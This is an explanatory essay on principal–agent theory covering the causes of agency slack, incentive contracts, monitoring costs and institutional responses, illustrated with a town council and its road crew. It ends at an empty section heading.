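# Why delegated agents deviate from their principals' wishes, and how institutions respond

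## What delegation is, and five reasons agents fall short

In delegation, one person or body gives another the authority to act on its behalf. Social scientists call the first the principal and the second the agent. Shareholders delegate to managers, voters to legislators, clients to lawyers, and governments to international organisations. The principal–agent problem is that agents rarely do exactly what their principals want. Agency theory, the study of this problem, began in the early 1970s. Zhang and Papagiannidis (2025) write in *Agency Theory* that it has become one of the most widely used frameworks in the social sciences. The theory is now also relevant to AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions towards a goal with limited human involvement.

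### Principals, agents and slack

The economist Stephen Ross (1973), in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, defined agency broadly, as one party acting for another, or representing it, in some domain of decisions. Employees are agents of their employers by that standard, and Ross found elements of agency even between the state and the people it governs. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, who study why governments hand powers to international organisations, use a stricter test in *Delegation under anarchy*, under which a principal must be able both to grant authority and to take it back. The US Congress becomes the president's principal when it authorises the president to write environmental regulations and keeps the right to withdraw that authority. Its power to remove a president by impeachment is not enough. Without such a test, they point out, almost anyone who can affect another's payoffs would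 count as a principal.

A town council that hires a crew to maintain its roads can tell from the crew's timesheets who worked and for how long, but not how long any repair will last. A patch over dry, well-packed stone and a patch over mud look alike when the crew leaves, and the difference shows only after a winter or two.

Agency slack is any action by the crew that the council does not want, whatever the cause. Shirking is putting in less effort than the principal wants, as when the crew packs each hole for two minutes when the job needs ten. Slippage is steering the result towards something other than what the principal wants, as when the crew works hard but spends the week resurfacing the lane where the foreman lives. Sabotage goes further, because the saboteur wants the principal's project to fail. A crew might leave water under its patches so that they break up and bring in more paid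 work, whereas a shirking crew would still be glad if its patches held.

Writers do not use these words consistently. Pollack (1999), in *Delegation, Agency and Agenda Setting in the Treaty of Amsterdam*, applies "shirking" to any divergence between an agent's behaviour and its principals' preferences, and mentions slippage separately. Hawkins and colleagues keep "slippage" for an agent that shifts policy towards its own preferences, which leaves out the agent that steers wrong by honest mistake. Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022), in *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?*, repeat that definition but also use the word for an agent that goes beyond its mandate. Their example is the US complaint that the World Trade Organization's appeal judges were making up rules of their own. (The broad sense, which takes in honest mistakes, is more useful for comparing theories that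 disagree about motives.)

Slack is also hard to observe. Heldt and colleagues compared sixteen United Nations institutions and inferred slack when member states hired someone to evaluate an institution, set up a committee to monitor it, cut its budget or reduced its staff. They acknowledge that member states also cut budgets for other reasons, that some slack goes unpunished, and that a principal may change its mind and punish an agent that has stayed within its mandate.

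Hawkins and colleagues distinguish discretion from autonomy. A principal grants discretion by setting the goal but not the steps, as when an officer orders a lieutenant to take a hill and leaves the tactics to him. Autonomy is the room to manoeuvre that an agent still has once the principal's controls are in place. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had discretion, since they could choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but they had little autonomy because the United States and other members of the Security Council constantly pressed them for particular results. An agent can use autonomy for the principal's benefit or against it, so freedom to act is not itself slack.

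### Five causes

The most familiar cause of slack is a difference of interests. The owner of the road crew keeps whatever the firm does not spend on asphalt, and so profits from thin patches. An introduction to the theory from Pitt Business, the University of Pittsburgh's business school, lists the usual forms: a hired manager may pursue his own goals, be lazy, or divert the company's profits to himself. The goals need not involve money. Pollack's case is the European Commission, which several scholars believe wants closer European integration than the member governments do. Such an agent is selfish only in that it puts its own preferences ahead of its principal's.

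A second source of trouble is that the principal cannot see everything the agent does or knows. *The Logic of Delegation*, a 1991 book by the political scientists Kiewiet and McCubbins summarised on adambrown.info, separates hidden actions from hidden information. The two minutes of packing are a hidden action. The hidden information might be that a broken drain is washing out Mill Lane from below, which the foreman knows because he has dug there. Economists speak of moral hazard when the principal sees only the results, which also depend on luck, and so cannot be sure what the agent did. Ross wrote the payoff as *w*(*a*, *θ*), where *a* is the agent's act and *θ* is the state of the world, which the agent does not know when it chooses. For the council, *a* is the way the crew packs the hole and *θ* is the weather. If a patch breaks up in February, the council cannot tell from the patch alone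 whether a careless crew or a hard frost was to blame.

Hidden action does the most harm when the agent's interests diverge from the principal's. In Ross's model, it does no harm when their interests align. If the fee gives the agent the same attitude to risky payoffs as the principal, the agent always picks the act the principal would most like. But the agent in that model makes no mistakes, and hidden action can also let honest mistakes persist. A crew that has always filled holes while they are wet, and thinks this is good practice, will go on doing it for years if nobody watches the work and the failures come too late to trace.

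Agents can also fall short because their instructions have gaps. Pollack, following the economist Oliver Williamson, observes that all but the simplest contracts are incomplete, meaning that they do not say what to do in every situation that may arise. Writing a complete contract would be impossible or would cost too much. Suppose the council's contract tells the crew to fill any hole deeper than four centimetres, and the crew finds one above a collapsed culvert. The crew could fill the hole, close the road, or spend the month's budget on the culvert, and the contract does not say which to do. Such gaps are also a reason to delegate. Governments that sign a treaty may set up a court so that someone can fill in the details later.

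A crew may know exactly what the council wants and want the same thing, but be unable to do it. If nobody on the crew can lay hot asphalt properly, a bonus for durable repairs will not produce any. The council would do better to spend its money on training than on inspectors. *Ready, willing, and able?* (Elston and Zhang, 2025) cites research suggesting that the responsiveness of government offices to politicians may depend as much on capacity as on incentives. A better-resourced office should be more able to follow new directions, whether or not it wants to. Principals sometimes choose agents who lack the necessary skills. Pitt Business describes a company that deliberately hires adaptable people and trains them, because people with exactly the right skills are scarce and expensive.

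The last cause is that the principal may be several people who disagree. The American Interest's *Principled Agents* (2013) gives the example of a police department that the mayor presses to reduce crime while minority groups press it to avoid racial profiling and brutality. It cannot fully satisfy both. Under the stricter definition that Hawkins and colleagues prefer, the minority groups are third parties, not principals, because they do not grant the police their authority and cannot revoke it. But a body that is plainly the principal can also be divided, as when one councillor wants the bus routes done first and another wants the lowest bill. Even a dutiful crew will disappoint one of them, and a crew with its own aims can take advantage of the disagreement. As Pollack points out, when principals need a majority or unanimous vote to punish an agent, the agent can deviate somewhat from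 their wishes before enough of them agree to act.

Suppose the council finds a crew that wants only to please it. This crew wouldn't lay thin patches to save its owner money, but the wet holes, the culvert, the missing training and the quarrelling councillors would still be problems. Of the five reasons, only diverging interests requires the agent to be selfish, even in the loose sense of the word.

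Accounts of agency theory usually start with self-interest, which Zhang and Papagiannidis list among the theory's basic assumptions about both parties. Hawkins and colleagues disagree, arguing that the framework assumes nothing in particular about what people want and fits altruists with limited understanding as well as egoists pursuing wealth. Even loyalty can cause agency problems. *Generalized Agency Problems* argues that company boards' deference to an errant chief executive may matter as much economically as the more familiar disloyalty of insiders to shareholders.

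### The ice cream cone problem

A willing agent can still fall short because he does not know what his principal wants. A man buying an ice cream cone for a friend, for example, would gladly bring back the flavour she likes, but she has not told him which it is. Ross had a term for the task of choosing for a principal without knowing the principal's preferences. The term does not appear in his 1973 paper, but the political scientist Barry Mitnick recalls it in *Origin of the Theory of Agency* (2006) from a conversation with Ross in about June 1973.

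Stronger incentives do little here. A reward for the right flavour makes the man keener to get it right but no better informed. A fee can carry some information, and Ross's paper allows that it may be the only means of communication when there are many agents. If there were a bonus for every year that a patch survives, the road crew would at least learn that the council cares about durability, but not whether it would rather have a smooth high street or passable farm lanes. To put that into the fee, the council would first have to work out its own preference and price it, which councils seldom do.

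According to Mitnick, Ross thought the problem was essentially insoluble as a pure problem of choice unless the agent learned more about the principal's preferences. Mitnick thought that society supplies much of what the agent lacks. People rely on norms, rules of thumb and what they have learned from others, and they can gather information indirectly or create it. The man buying the cone might ask his friend's sister. The road crew might read last year's complaints, or start with the route to the school because towns generally want that.

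Ross was right that an agent can't tell from the choice itself which flavour the principal wants, and Mitnick was surely right that agents seldom have so little to go on. But many of Mitnick's social clues are guesses about what principals usually want, so they will mislead an agent whose principal is unusual.

### Two theories from one university

By early 1973, Ross and Mitnick had each begun a theory of agency at the University of Pennsylvania. Ross, a young member of the economics faculty, presented his paper at the economists' meeting of December 1972 and published it the following May. He treated agency as a problem of incentives, asking what fee the principal should offer given how the agent will respond. Mitnick, a doctoral student in political science, began writing on agency in the autumn of 1972 and presented a long paper to the American Political Science Association in 1973. He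 studied the institutions that people build around agents because agents are imperfect. Early in 1973 Stephen Elkin, a professor at the university, asked Mitnick about his dissertation topic and then told him to talk to Ross, who had recently given a paper on what he called the theory of agency. Mitnick answered that he had arrived at the same name, partly from studying the law of agency.

The fullest account of this story is Mitnick's own, and he has a stake in it. He complains in it that scholars have largely forgotten his part. The dates of the two papers are public record, but the exchange with Elkin, the meeting with Ross and the ice cream cone all rest on his memory. He also says that he read Ross's paper when it came out and added a short critique of it to his own before the political scientists met. He therefore claims to have developed the theory independently, but not to have written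 everything in the paper he presented without knowing Ross's work.

The sociologist Susan Shapiro offers some support. Her survey *Agency Theory* (2005), in the *Annual Review of Sociology*, begins with the economists' version, which she says casts a very long shadow over the social sciences. Mitnick quotes her as writing that a general theory emerged in political science at the same time as in economics, "apparently independently". The evidence seems to justify her "apparently". She is also not entirely independent of Mitnick, who says she already had many of his papers when she wrote on agency in 1987. Twenty years after her review, Zhang and Papagiannidis call the two contributions "largely independent".

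Suppose the council has known for years that its patches fail early, and the crew knows that the council knows. Economists would look for the deviation that remains under the best contract the council could write. Mitnick, in *Papers on the Theory of Agency*, holds that perfect behaviour is not worth what it would take to secure, and that institutions develop around the imperfection. Many political scientists would ask about procedures, complaints and how the council chose the crew, while those who put duty first would ask whether the crew feels any loyalty to the town. All of them are trying to explain why deviation persists when everyone involved knows about it.

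## The economists' view: deviation is what remains after the best contract

On the economists' account, the council's patches keep failing early because every way of making them last would cost more than the failures do. A fee that produced perfect work would expose the crew to so much risk, or pay it so much, that the council would be worse off than with some bad patches. The council therefore writes the best contract it can and tolerates the remaining deviation.

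### Agency costs

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) divides the cost of delegating into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of its own good conduct (bonding), and the residual loss. The residual loss is the value still lost to deviation after all worthwhile monitoring and bonding are in place. For the council, the inspector's salary is a monitoring cost. The crew might leave a deposit that it forfeits if too many patches break up in the first winter, and going without that money is a bonding cost. Some patches will still fail that would have lasted if the crew had packed them as carefully as its own driveway, and their value is the residual loss.

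Jensen and Meckling used "monitoring" to cover budget limits, pay policies and operating rules as well as watching the agent. They also thought that agency costs arise in any cooperative effort, including writing their paper together.

Jensen and Meckling's main case is the company. An owner who runs his own firm pays for every pound of a needlessly grand office. If he sells 40 per cent of the shares and stays on as manager, he pays only 60 pence of each pound, so he will probably choose a grander office. Investors who foresee this will pay less for the shares, so the owner bears the cost in the end and has a reason to accept limits on his spending. This is why managers may voluntarily publish accounts and hire outside auditors. But he will stop paying for audits once another pound of auditing saves less than a pound. The firm is then worth less than under a sole owner, and Jensen and Meckling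 call this "perfectly consistent with efficiency", since nobody involved has a cheaper way to close the gap.

They assumed that people had already found the best available contract, and asked what sort of firm would result. Other economists worked out what the best contract looks like and why it still leaves a loss.

### The trade-off between effort and risk

Harris and Raviv (1979) observe that in Ross's model the principal's and agent's interests diverge only because they feel differently about risk. Because the agent in the model does not mind work, Ross could conclude that the need to motivate the agent does not conflict with efficiency for a broad class of payoffs, including problems in which the agent has to guess an unknown quantity as closely as possible. Road crews are harder to motivate, because packing a hole for ten minutes is more tiring than packing it for two.

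The standard model of effort is a simple case of the one in Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. The crew chooses an effort *e*, and its output is

*x* = *e* + *ε*,

where *ε* is luck, with an average of zero and a variance of *σ*². The council sees *x* but not *e*. It pays a fixed sum *s* plus a share *b* of the output. Effort costs the crew *c*·*e*²/2, so each extra bit of effort is harder than the one before. The crew also dislikes risk, to a degree *r*. Taking all this together, the job is worth

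*s* + *b*·*e* − *c*·*e*²/2 − *r*·*b*²·*σ*²/2

to the crew. The last term is the price of risk. A share *b* of an uncertain output gives the crew an income with variance *b*²·*σ*², and the crew would give up *r*/2 times that variance to receive the average for certain.

The crew chooses its effort first. A little more effort brings in *b* per unit and costs *c*·*e* per unit, so the crew raises its effort until the two are equal, at *e* = *b*/*c*. The fixed sum does not affect this choice.

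Now the council chooses *b*. It has to leave the crew at least as well off as it would be elsewhere, which it can do by adjusting *s*. Since *s* only moves money from one side to the other, the council does best by making the total as large as possible and then setting *s* so that the crew gets just enough. With *e* = *b*/*c*, the total surplus is

*b*/*c* − *b*²/(2*c*) − *r*·*b*²·*σ*²/2.

This is greatest where its slope is zero, that is, where 1/*c* − *b*/*c* − *r*·*b*·*σ*² = 0. Solving for *b* gives

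*b* = 1/(1 + *r*·*c*·*σ*²).

The share should be smaller when the crew is more afraid of risk, when luck matters more, and when extra effort is a greater burden. If *r*, *c* and *σ*² all equal 1, the surplus is *b* − *b*², and the contracts compare as follows.

| Crew's share *b* | Effort | Output less cost of effort | Cost of risk | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.219 | 0.031 | 0.188 |
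| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.469 | 0.281 | 0.188 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the council could observe and dictate effort, it would require an effort of 1 and pay a flat wage, and the surplus would be 0.5. When effort is hidden, the council does best by giving the crew half of the output, which leads to an effort of 0.5 and a surplus of 0.25. Half of the missing 0.25 compensates the crew for bearing risk, and the other half is surplus lost because the crew works less. The council could get the ideal effort by giving the crew the whole output, but the crew would then need 0.5 in compensation for the risk, which would use up the entire surplus. Everyone in the model knows that the crew will work half as hard as it ideally would. If better inspection cut the variance of luck to a quarter, the surplus would rise to 0.4, so the council should pay at most 0.15 for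 that inspection.

In 1987, Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a fixed share is the best possible contract if the agent works continuously, luck arrives little by little, and the agent can see the running total. By contrast, a crew promised a bonus for reaching a target could ease off for the rest of the year once it was nearly sure of reaching it. Holmstrom and Milgrom think the model best suits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year.

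Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, allowed pay to take almost any form and still found a loss. If the agent dislikes both risk and effort, and no result can prove that it shirked, even the best contract is worse than the ideal, and the principal would still like the agent to work harder. In one example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. The ideal effort is 1, but under the best contract the repairman puts in only 1/2, so the average running time is half as long.

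Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), points out that the principal in such a contract already knows what the agent did, because it designed the fee to bring about a particular effort. If a patch breaks up in February, the council in the model knows that luck was to blame. It docks the crew's pay anyway, because a crew that expected the council to forgive bad luck would have had no reason to pack the hole well. The size of the penalty depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is after hard work than after shirking. The council would use the same ratio if it were trying to find out what the crew had done.

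This leads to what economists call the informativeness principle, which holds that a free additional signal is worth using whenever it adds information about what the agent did, however noisy it is. The council should therefore look at how patches in neighbouring towns survived the same frost. The crew has no control over those patches, but the comparison removes some of the luck from its pay. The principle also explains the common insurance arrangement in which the householder pays a fixed amount towards each burglary and the insurer pays the rest. This is the right split if locking the doors makes a burglary less likely but has no effect on how much a burglar takes.

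### Agents who cannot pay for failure

Good work can be expensive even when the agent doesn't mind risk, because the agent may have no savings. The council can't fine a road crew without savings for bad work, nor can it sell that crew the whole job. In such a sale, the crew would pay a sum in advance and keep all the benefits of good roads, so it would pack every hole as carefully as if it owned the road.

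Suppose careful packing costs the crew 3 and raises the chance that a road survives the winter from 0.5 to 0.8. The council can pay a bonus if the road survives but cannot fine the crew if it fails. With a bonus of *B*, careful work is worth 0.8*B* − 3 to the crew and careless work is worth 0.5*B*. The crew will take care only if 0.3*B* is at least 3, so the bonus has to be at least 10. With a bonus of 10, the crew expects to receive 8, which leaves 5 after the cost of its effort. If it could earn nothing elsewhere, this 5 is an agency rent, which is the amount an agent earns above the least it would accept because the principal cannot see everything the agent knows or does.

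The rent is smaller when results are better evidence of effort. If careless packing succeeded only 0.2 of the time, a bonus of 5 would be enough, expected pay would be 4 and the rent would be 1. In this example the rent equals the cost of effort, which is 3, divided by the likelihood ratio minus one. The likelihood ratio is the chance that a road survives with careful packing divided by the chance that it survives with careless packing. It is 1.6 in the first case, which gives a rent of 3/0.6 = 5, and 4 in the second, which gives a rent of 3/3 = 1.

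A council may also accept bad work to avoid paying a rent. In the first case, if *V* is the value of a road that survives, careful packing adds 0.3*V* and costs 3, so it is worth doing when *V* is more than 10. But the council has to pay 8 for careful packing and nothing for careless packing, so it will pay for care only if *V* is more than about 26.7. When *V* is between those two values, the council knowingly accepts careless patches, though it would have paid for careful ones if it could have watched the work.

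### Work that nobody measures

These models had trouble explaining why most employees receive a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom were equally puzzled that home remodelling contracts so seldom reward the builder for finishing on time, though delays are common and miserable for the homeowner. They argued that the explanation lay in the agent's other tasks.

Their best-known example is the teacher. Tests can measure basic skills fairly well but not curiosity or creative thinking. If a school pays teachers by test scores, it gives them a reason to move their attention from the second kind of teaching to the first. The right bonus for the measured task therefore depends on how strongly the two tasks compete for the agent's attention. In their model it rises and falls with

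*B*₁ − *B*₂·*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂,

where *B*₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task and the rest is the value of the unmeasured effort that it displaces. (*B*₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured effort, and *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is how much of it the agent drops for each bit of effort added to the measured task.) If the displaced work is valuable enough, the best bonus is zero, even when the measurement itself is perfect. It may even be negative.

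In an extreme case, suppose the road crew divides its day between filling holes, which the council can count, and packing them, which it cannot. The crew will work eight hours for a flat wage, and the value of its work is the hours of filling multiplied by the hours of packing. On a flat wage the crew does not care how it divides its time, so it does as the council asks and spends four hours on each task, producing a value of 16. A bonus for each hole, however small, makes filling pay better than packing. The crew then spends the whole day filling, perhaps for ten hours instead of eight, and the value falls to zero because it does no packing.

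Flat pay works well here only because the crew will do eight hours' work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume this because people get some pleasure from work, up to a point. Most earlier models had treated all work as unpleasant, which implies that an employee on a flat wage would do nothing. The case for weak incentives in the two-task model therefore depends on some goodwill that the model does not explain.

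They also point out that a principal can encourage a task without paying for it, by removing something that competes with it. They predict that an employer will let a salesperson on commission do more personal business in working hours than an official on a fixed wage, because the commission already draws the salesperson back to work. The principal can also give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. The council could pay one crew by the hole and pay a second crew a flat wage to do the packing.

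It is hard to say how much of the original puzzle this explains. Holmström and Milgrom themselves mention a rival explanation for the remodelling contracts: homeowners keep changing the design, which would nullify any deadline. But strong incentives do have bad effects on unmeasured work. In his Nobel lecture, Holmström cited the American bank Wells Fargo, where some managers sold phony accounts to increase their bonuses. After 25 years of work on incentives, he concluded that strong financial incentives inside firms "can be very dysfunctional" and that it is sometimes best not to pay for performance at all.

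### Who decides when the contract has a gap

The contracts in these models can cover anything that both sides observe. Real contracts are incomplete, as the crew found at the collapsed culvert, and in 1986 the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart built a theory of ownership on this fact. In their theory, the owner of an asset holds residual control rights, meaning the right to decide every use of the asset that the contract does not settle.

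Control matters because it affects what people are willing to invest. Suppose the crew could spend 6 learning a winter method that would save 10 but works only with one particular road roller. Nobody can describe the method well enough in advance to put it in a contract. If the council owns the roller, it can refuse to lend it until the two sides agree on how to divide the saving. An even split would give the crew 5, less than the 6 it would spend, so it never learns the method. If the crew owns the roller and could sell the same work to other towns, it can hold out for the full 10, so it learns the method. But the council will then hesitate to prepare its lanes for a roller that the crew might take elsewhere.

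On this theory, the side whose investment matters more should own the asset, and the other side will invest too little. The residual loss then consists of investments that nobody makes. Better inspection would not prevent this loss, because both sides can already see what is happening but have no contract that a court could apply to it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom arrived at a different theory of ownership, one that doesn't depend on gaps in the contract. The wear on a roller is hard to value, so a crew that uses the council's roller and earns a bonus for each hole will tend to wear it out, and should receive a flat wage instead. A crew with its own roller already has a reason to look after it, and can safely be paid much more for each hole. They found the same pattern in fast food. At the time, people who ran franchised restaurants paid royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales and kept the rest,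 while managers of company-owned restaurants usually received no explicit incentive.

Either theory could explain that contrast through ownership. A better test comes from firms that made electronic components, many of which employed their own sales staff in some districts and used independent agents in others. Anderson and Schmittlein, whose research Holmstrom and Milgrom cite, found that the best predictor of an in-house sales force was the difficulty of measuring each person's sales. If fear of wasted investment drives ownership, specialised training should also have predicted an in-house sales force, but it did not. These findings favour the measurement theory, at least for sales staff in one industry.

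### Limits instead of pay

Sometimes the principal cannot vary the agent's pay. For example, a council official on a fixed salary decides how many loads of asphalt to buy each winter. The right number depends on damage that only she can assess, and is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. She always wants 2 more than the right number, perhaps because she hates running out. The council's loss is the square of the difference between the number she buys and the right number.

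If the council lets her decide, she buys 2 too many every winter and the loss is 4. If the council always buys 5, the average loss is about 8.3, because it ignores what she knows. The council can do better than either by letting her choose any number up to a maximum, and the best maximum is 8. She still buys 2 too many when the town needs 6 or fewer. When it needs more than 6, she buys 8, which is sometimes slightly too many and sometimes slightly too few. The average loss over all winters falls to about 2.9.

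Raising the limit would help in the worst winters, when the town needs more than 8 loads, but it would let the official buy even more when the town needs between 6 and 8. At a limit of 8 these two effects are equal. The limit should be tighter the more her wishes differ from the council's, and if she always wanted 5 loads too many, the council would do best to choose the number itself. Even under the best limit she buys too much in about eight winters out of ten, which the council accepts because it needs her judgement.

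Holmstrom and Milgrom describe constraints on what agents may do as substitutes for performance pay, and expect principals to use them widely where performance is hard to assess. The economists' view is therefore broader than its critics sometimes acknowledge, because it can cover budget ceilings, lists of permitted purchases and rules about outside work even when the principal pays no bonus.

### How much depends on the assumptions

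Small changes in these models can make the deviation disappear. In his lecture, Holmström lists three cases in which the principal gets the ideal effort even though it cannot see what the agent does. In the first, luck plays no part. In the second, the agent does not mind risk (and can pay for failure, as the rent example shows). In the third, some results are possible only if the agent shirked. If a well-packed patch never failed in its first six months, for example, one early failure would prove that the crew had been careless. The council could threaten a ruinous penalty for such a failure, and the crew would pack every hole properly and never have to pay.

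The shape of the best contract is equally sensitive. In Holmstrom's 1979 model, pay can rise with output at a steady, increasing or decreasing rate, and in some cases it rises, falls and rises again. Where it falls, the agent earns less for producing more, because higher output there is a sign of lower effort. Few employers would sign such a contract. Holmstrom also had to assume that the agent has only one best response to the contract, and regretted that he could seldom show this.

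Economists have since repaired some of this. Holmstrom's proof relied on a shortcut called the first-order approach, which checks only that the agent could not gain from a small change in effort. The shortcut can give wrong answers, and Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2018), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, studied the value of extra signals without it. But Holmstrom's result still shows only that an extra signal has some value, not how much. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting*, acknowledge that it is hard to compare the benefit of more precise signals with their cost. A council needs to make that comparison when deciding whether to hire an inspector.

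The argument also risks being circular. If residual loss means whatever deviation remains after all worthwhile precautions, an economist can call almost any bad remedy efficient by supposing that a better one would have cost too much. Jensen and Meckling assumed that people find the best contract, and did not test it. Economists can answer that the theory predicts how contracts should change with circumstances, even where nobody can measure the ideal contract. For instance, pay should depend less on results where results are noisier, and firms should avoid strong bonuses where important work is hard to measure. The sales-force evidence supports the second prediction, but it shows only that the firms had moved in the right direction, not that they had found the best contract.

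Zhang and Papagiannidis think the theory works as expected where goals are clear, results are measurable, contracts are enforceable and monitoring is credible, as is often the case in finance and accounting. Much delegated work does not meet these conditions.

The assumption about the principal's knowledge seems to matter most for ordinary councils and firms. The principal in these models cannot see what the agent does, but it knows what the agent could do, what the agent likes, and how the agent will respond to any fee. Ross suggested that a principal who was unsure of the agent's response could treat it as one more random quantity, though he added that this worked "formally, at least". Holmstrom showed that much the same results hold when the agent learns something about the job after signing. Both replies assume a principal who knows the possibilities but is unsure which is true, so they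 do not help one who has failed to think of a possibility. A bank that had foreseen phony accounts, for example, would presumably have designed a different bonus.

Holmström met this problem before he was an economist. As a 23-year-old mathematician at the Finnish company Ahlstrom, he had to collect data from its factories for a model that would advise head office on where to invest. The people at the factories wanted to know which numbers would bring them the most money. He recalled that good data would have been hard to get even from entirely honest managers, and he advised the company to give up the project. He then proposed making the factories pay for their capital in a sort of internal market. This also failed, and he said in his lecture he had made nearly every mistake a beginner can make.

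Finally, someone has to enforce the contract. The crew will work for a bonus only if it expects the council to pay, and the council will rely on a deposit only if it can keep the money when the patches fail. Economists usually leave enforcement to the courts or to reputation. Holmstrom noticed that firms often judge employees on information their contracts never mention, and suggested that firms do so fairly because they want to be able to hire in future. That is plausible for a large employer in a town where workers talk to one another, but less so for a firm that hires strangers once. A judge, meanwhile, cannot enforce a clause about packing if nobody can show how the crew packed. Judges and auditors are also agents, with their own reasons to cut corners. Jensen and Meckling recognised how much depended on the law and the police powers of the state, but left that analysis to another paper.

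## The institutional view: perfect control does not pay, so institutions grow around imperfection

Mitnick's institutional theory of agency is mainly about the courts, auditors and inspectors that economists usually take for granted. Like the economists, one of whom gave him the idea, Mitnick holds that perfect control costs more than it is worth.

### Alchian's remark

In 1965 the economist Armen Alchian reviewed several theories of the firm, including Oliver Williamson's model of managers who spend some of the company's money on themselves and keep their jobs. Alchian remarked that owners have to pay to detect and police such managers, and should forgo policing that costs more than the profits it would save. Mitnick recalls realising that the point applied to every kind of agent, including lawyers, diplomats and regulators.

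Alchian and Harold Demsetz made a similar argument about teamwork in 1972. Essential Scholars (2023) illustrates it with students who write research papers in groups. The students knew one another's strengths better than the professor did, and they could keep a shirker out of future projects. But the group leader earned nothing extra for keeping order, could not dismiss anyone, and had to keep studying alongside anyone they accused. So some shirking remained, and any stricter arrangement would probably have been more trouble than the shirking it prevented.

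Mitnick built a general theory on this reasoning. He argued that principals rationally leave some deviation uncorrected, and that society then creates institutions to deal with it.

### How much monitoring is worth buying

Suppose bad patches would cost the council 100 a week if nobody checked the crew, and *m* hours of inspection reduce this loss to 100/(1 + *m*). An hour of inspection costs 4, so the council's total cost is

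4*m* + 100/(1 + *m*).

The first hour is well worth its cost because it cuts the loss from 100 to 50. The fourth cuts the loss from 25 to 20, saving 5 at a cost of 4. A fifth would save only about 3.3, so the council stops at four hours and accepts a loss of 20.

More generally, let *S* be the stake, meaning the loss when nobody monitors, and let *c* be the price of an hour. The total cost is lowest where another hour saves exactly what it costs, that is, where *S*/(1 + *m*)² = *c*. This gives

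*m* = √(*S*/*c*) − 1,

and the loss that remains is √(*S*·*c*). As long as inspection costs anything at all, some loss remains.

| Stake | Price of an hour | Hours chosen | Spent on monitoring | Remaining loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| 100 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| 400 | 4 | 9 | 36 | 40 | 76 |
| 400, of which 300 falls on outsiders | 4 | 4 | 16 | 80 | 96 |

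If inspection costs a quarter as much, the remaining loss halves. If the stake is four times as large, the council inspects for more than twice as long but still loses twice as much. A large remaining loss therefore does not by itself show that the principal has been careless.

In the last row of the table, the council buys too little inspection. Bad patches do 400 of damage, but 300 of this is to the cars of drivers from other towns. The council considers only its own 100, so it again buys four hours of inspection. It spends 16 and loses 20, while the drivers lose 60, for a total of 96. Nine hours of inspection would reduce the total to 76. The five extra hours would leave the council 10 worse off and the drivers 30 better off, so the drivers could afford to pay for them. But the drivers live in different towns and have probably never met, which would make the payment hard to arrange.

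The amount of deviation that suits the principal may therefore be too much for everyone else. Lobbying is a possible example. Stephenson and Jackson (2010), in *Lobbyists as Imperfect Agents*, point out that most interest groups rely on professional lobbyists, whose interests may differ from their clients', and suggest that this may bias public policy. Clients have little reason to consider any harm to the public from that bias when they decide how closely to watch their lobbyists.

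### Where "never perfect" is too strong

In Mitnick's usual statement of the theory, agents never behave exactly as the principal prefers, because it does not pay to make them perfect. This follows only if monitoring has diminishing returns. Suppose instead that returns are constant, and each hour of inspection removes 10 of the loss until none is left after ten hours. At 4 an hour, the council buys all ten hours and no deviation remains. At 12 an hour, it buys none. Some deviation survives only if finding the last of it costs more than the harm it does.

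That is usually true of work like packing holes, but some checks are both cheap and complete. If the council installs a weighbridge at the depot gate, it can weigh every lorry of asphalt for almost nothing and practically end short deliveries. An agent may also do exactly what the principal wants without any monitoring. In his university profile, Mitnick makes the milder claim that principals rarely obtain perfect agency, which is the version his argument supports.

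### Four ways of living with deviation

In the first example, the council still loses 20 a week after buying all the inspection worth paying for. Mitnick holds that institutions manage such imperfections, buffer them, adapt to them or become chronically distorted by them.

Managing agents means supervising them closely enough to keep deviation within bounds. Governments supervise their own officials mostly through investigations. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (2003) observes that police officers are not rewarded for making arrests, or benefit officials for refusing claims. Instead, commissions, tribunals and less formal overseers examine the details of cases. These investigations are costly, and the overseers do not choose cases at random. Some of the tribunals are permanent, so governments evidently expect officials to keep making bad decisions.

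Buffering limits the harm from deviation without removing the deviation. The council might insure itself against claims from drivers who hit potholes, or cap what the crew can spend on one job, but neither would make the crew pack holes more carefully.

The economist Laffont and a co-author found a similar response in a model of regulation. If a regulated firm keeps whatever it saves on costs, it gains a great deal from a friendly regulator who overstates what those costs should be. The response is to reduce what interest groups can gain from regulation, partly by giving regulated firms weaker incentives. A biased regulator can then help the firm less, though the firm also has less reason to cut its costs. Weaker incentives do more than buffer against bias, since a firm with less to gain will also put less effort into winning the regulator over.

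Principals adapt by changing their own habits to suit the agent's failings. Pitt Business describes a Jeep that Mitnick and his wife once owned, which went back to the dealer 50 times in a year. The dealer never did all the work correctly, but Mitnick took the Jeep home anyway if the remaining faults did not affect safety, and brought it back when something else went wrong. Insisting on a perfect repair would have left the family without a car, which was worse than living with the faults.

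An institution becomes chronically distorted when the deviation it was meant to handle permanently changes how it behaves or what it is for. Suppose the council fines the crew for every failed patch and gives the money to the library. After a few years the library cannot open on Saturdays without the fines, so councillors who want it open have a reason to keep a careless crew.

Something like this may happen to police forces. *Public Outcry and Police Behavior* cites research on the distortions that asset seizures created in the war on drugs, and on towns that issue more traffic tickets when their budgets are tight. A town that relied on the extra tickets every year would have a financial interest in bad driving, though a few more tickets in one bad year would not be chronic distortion. The comparison is loose because drivers are not the town's agents. Stronger evidence would have to come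 from institutions with long records of dealing with their own agents.

### The policing paradox

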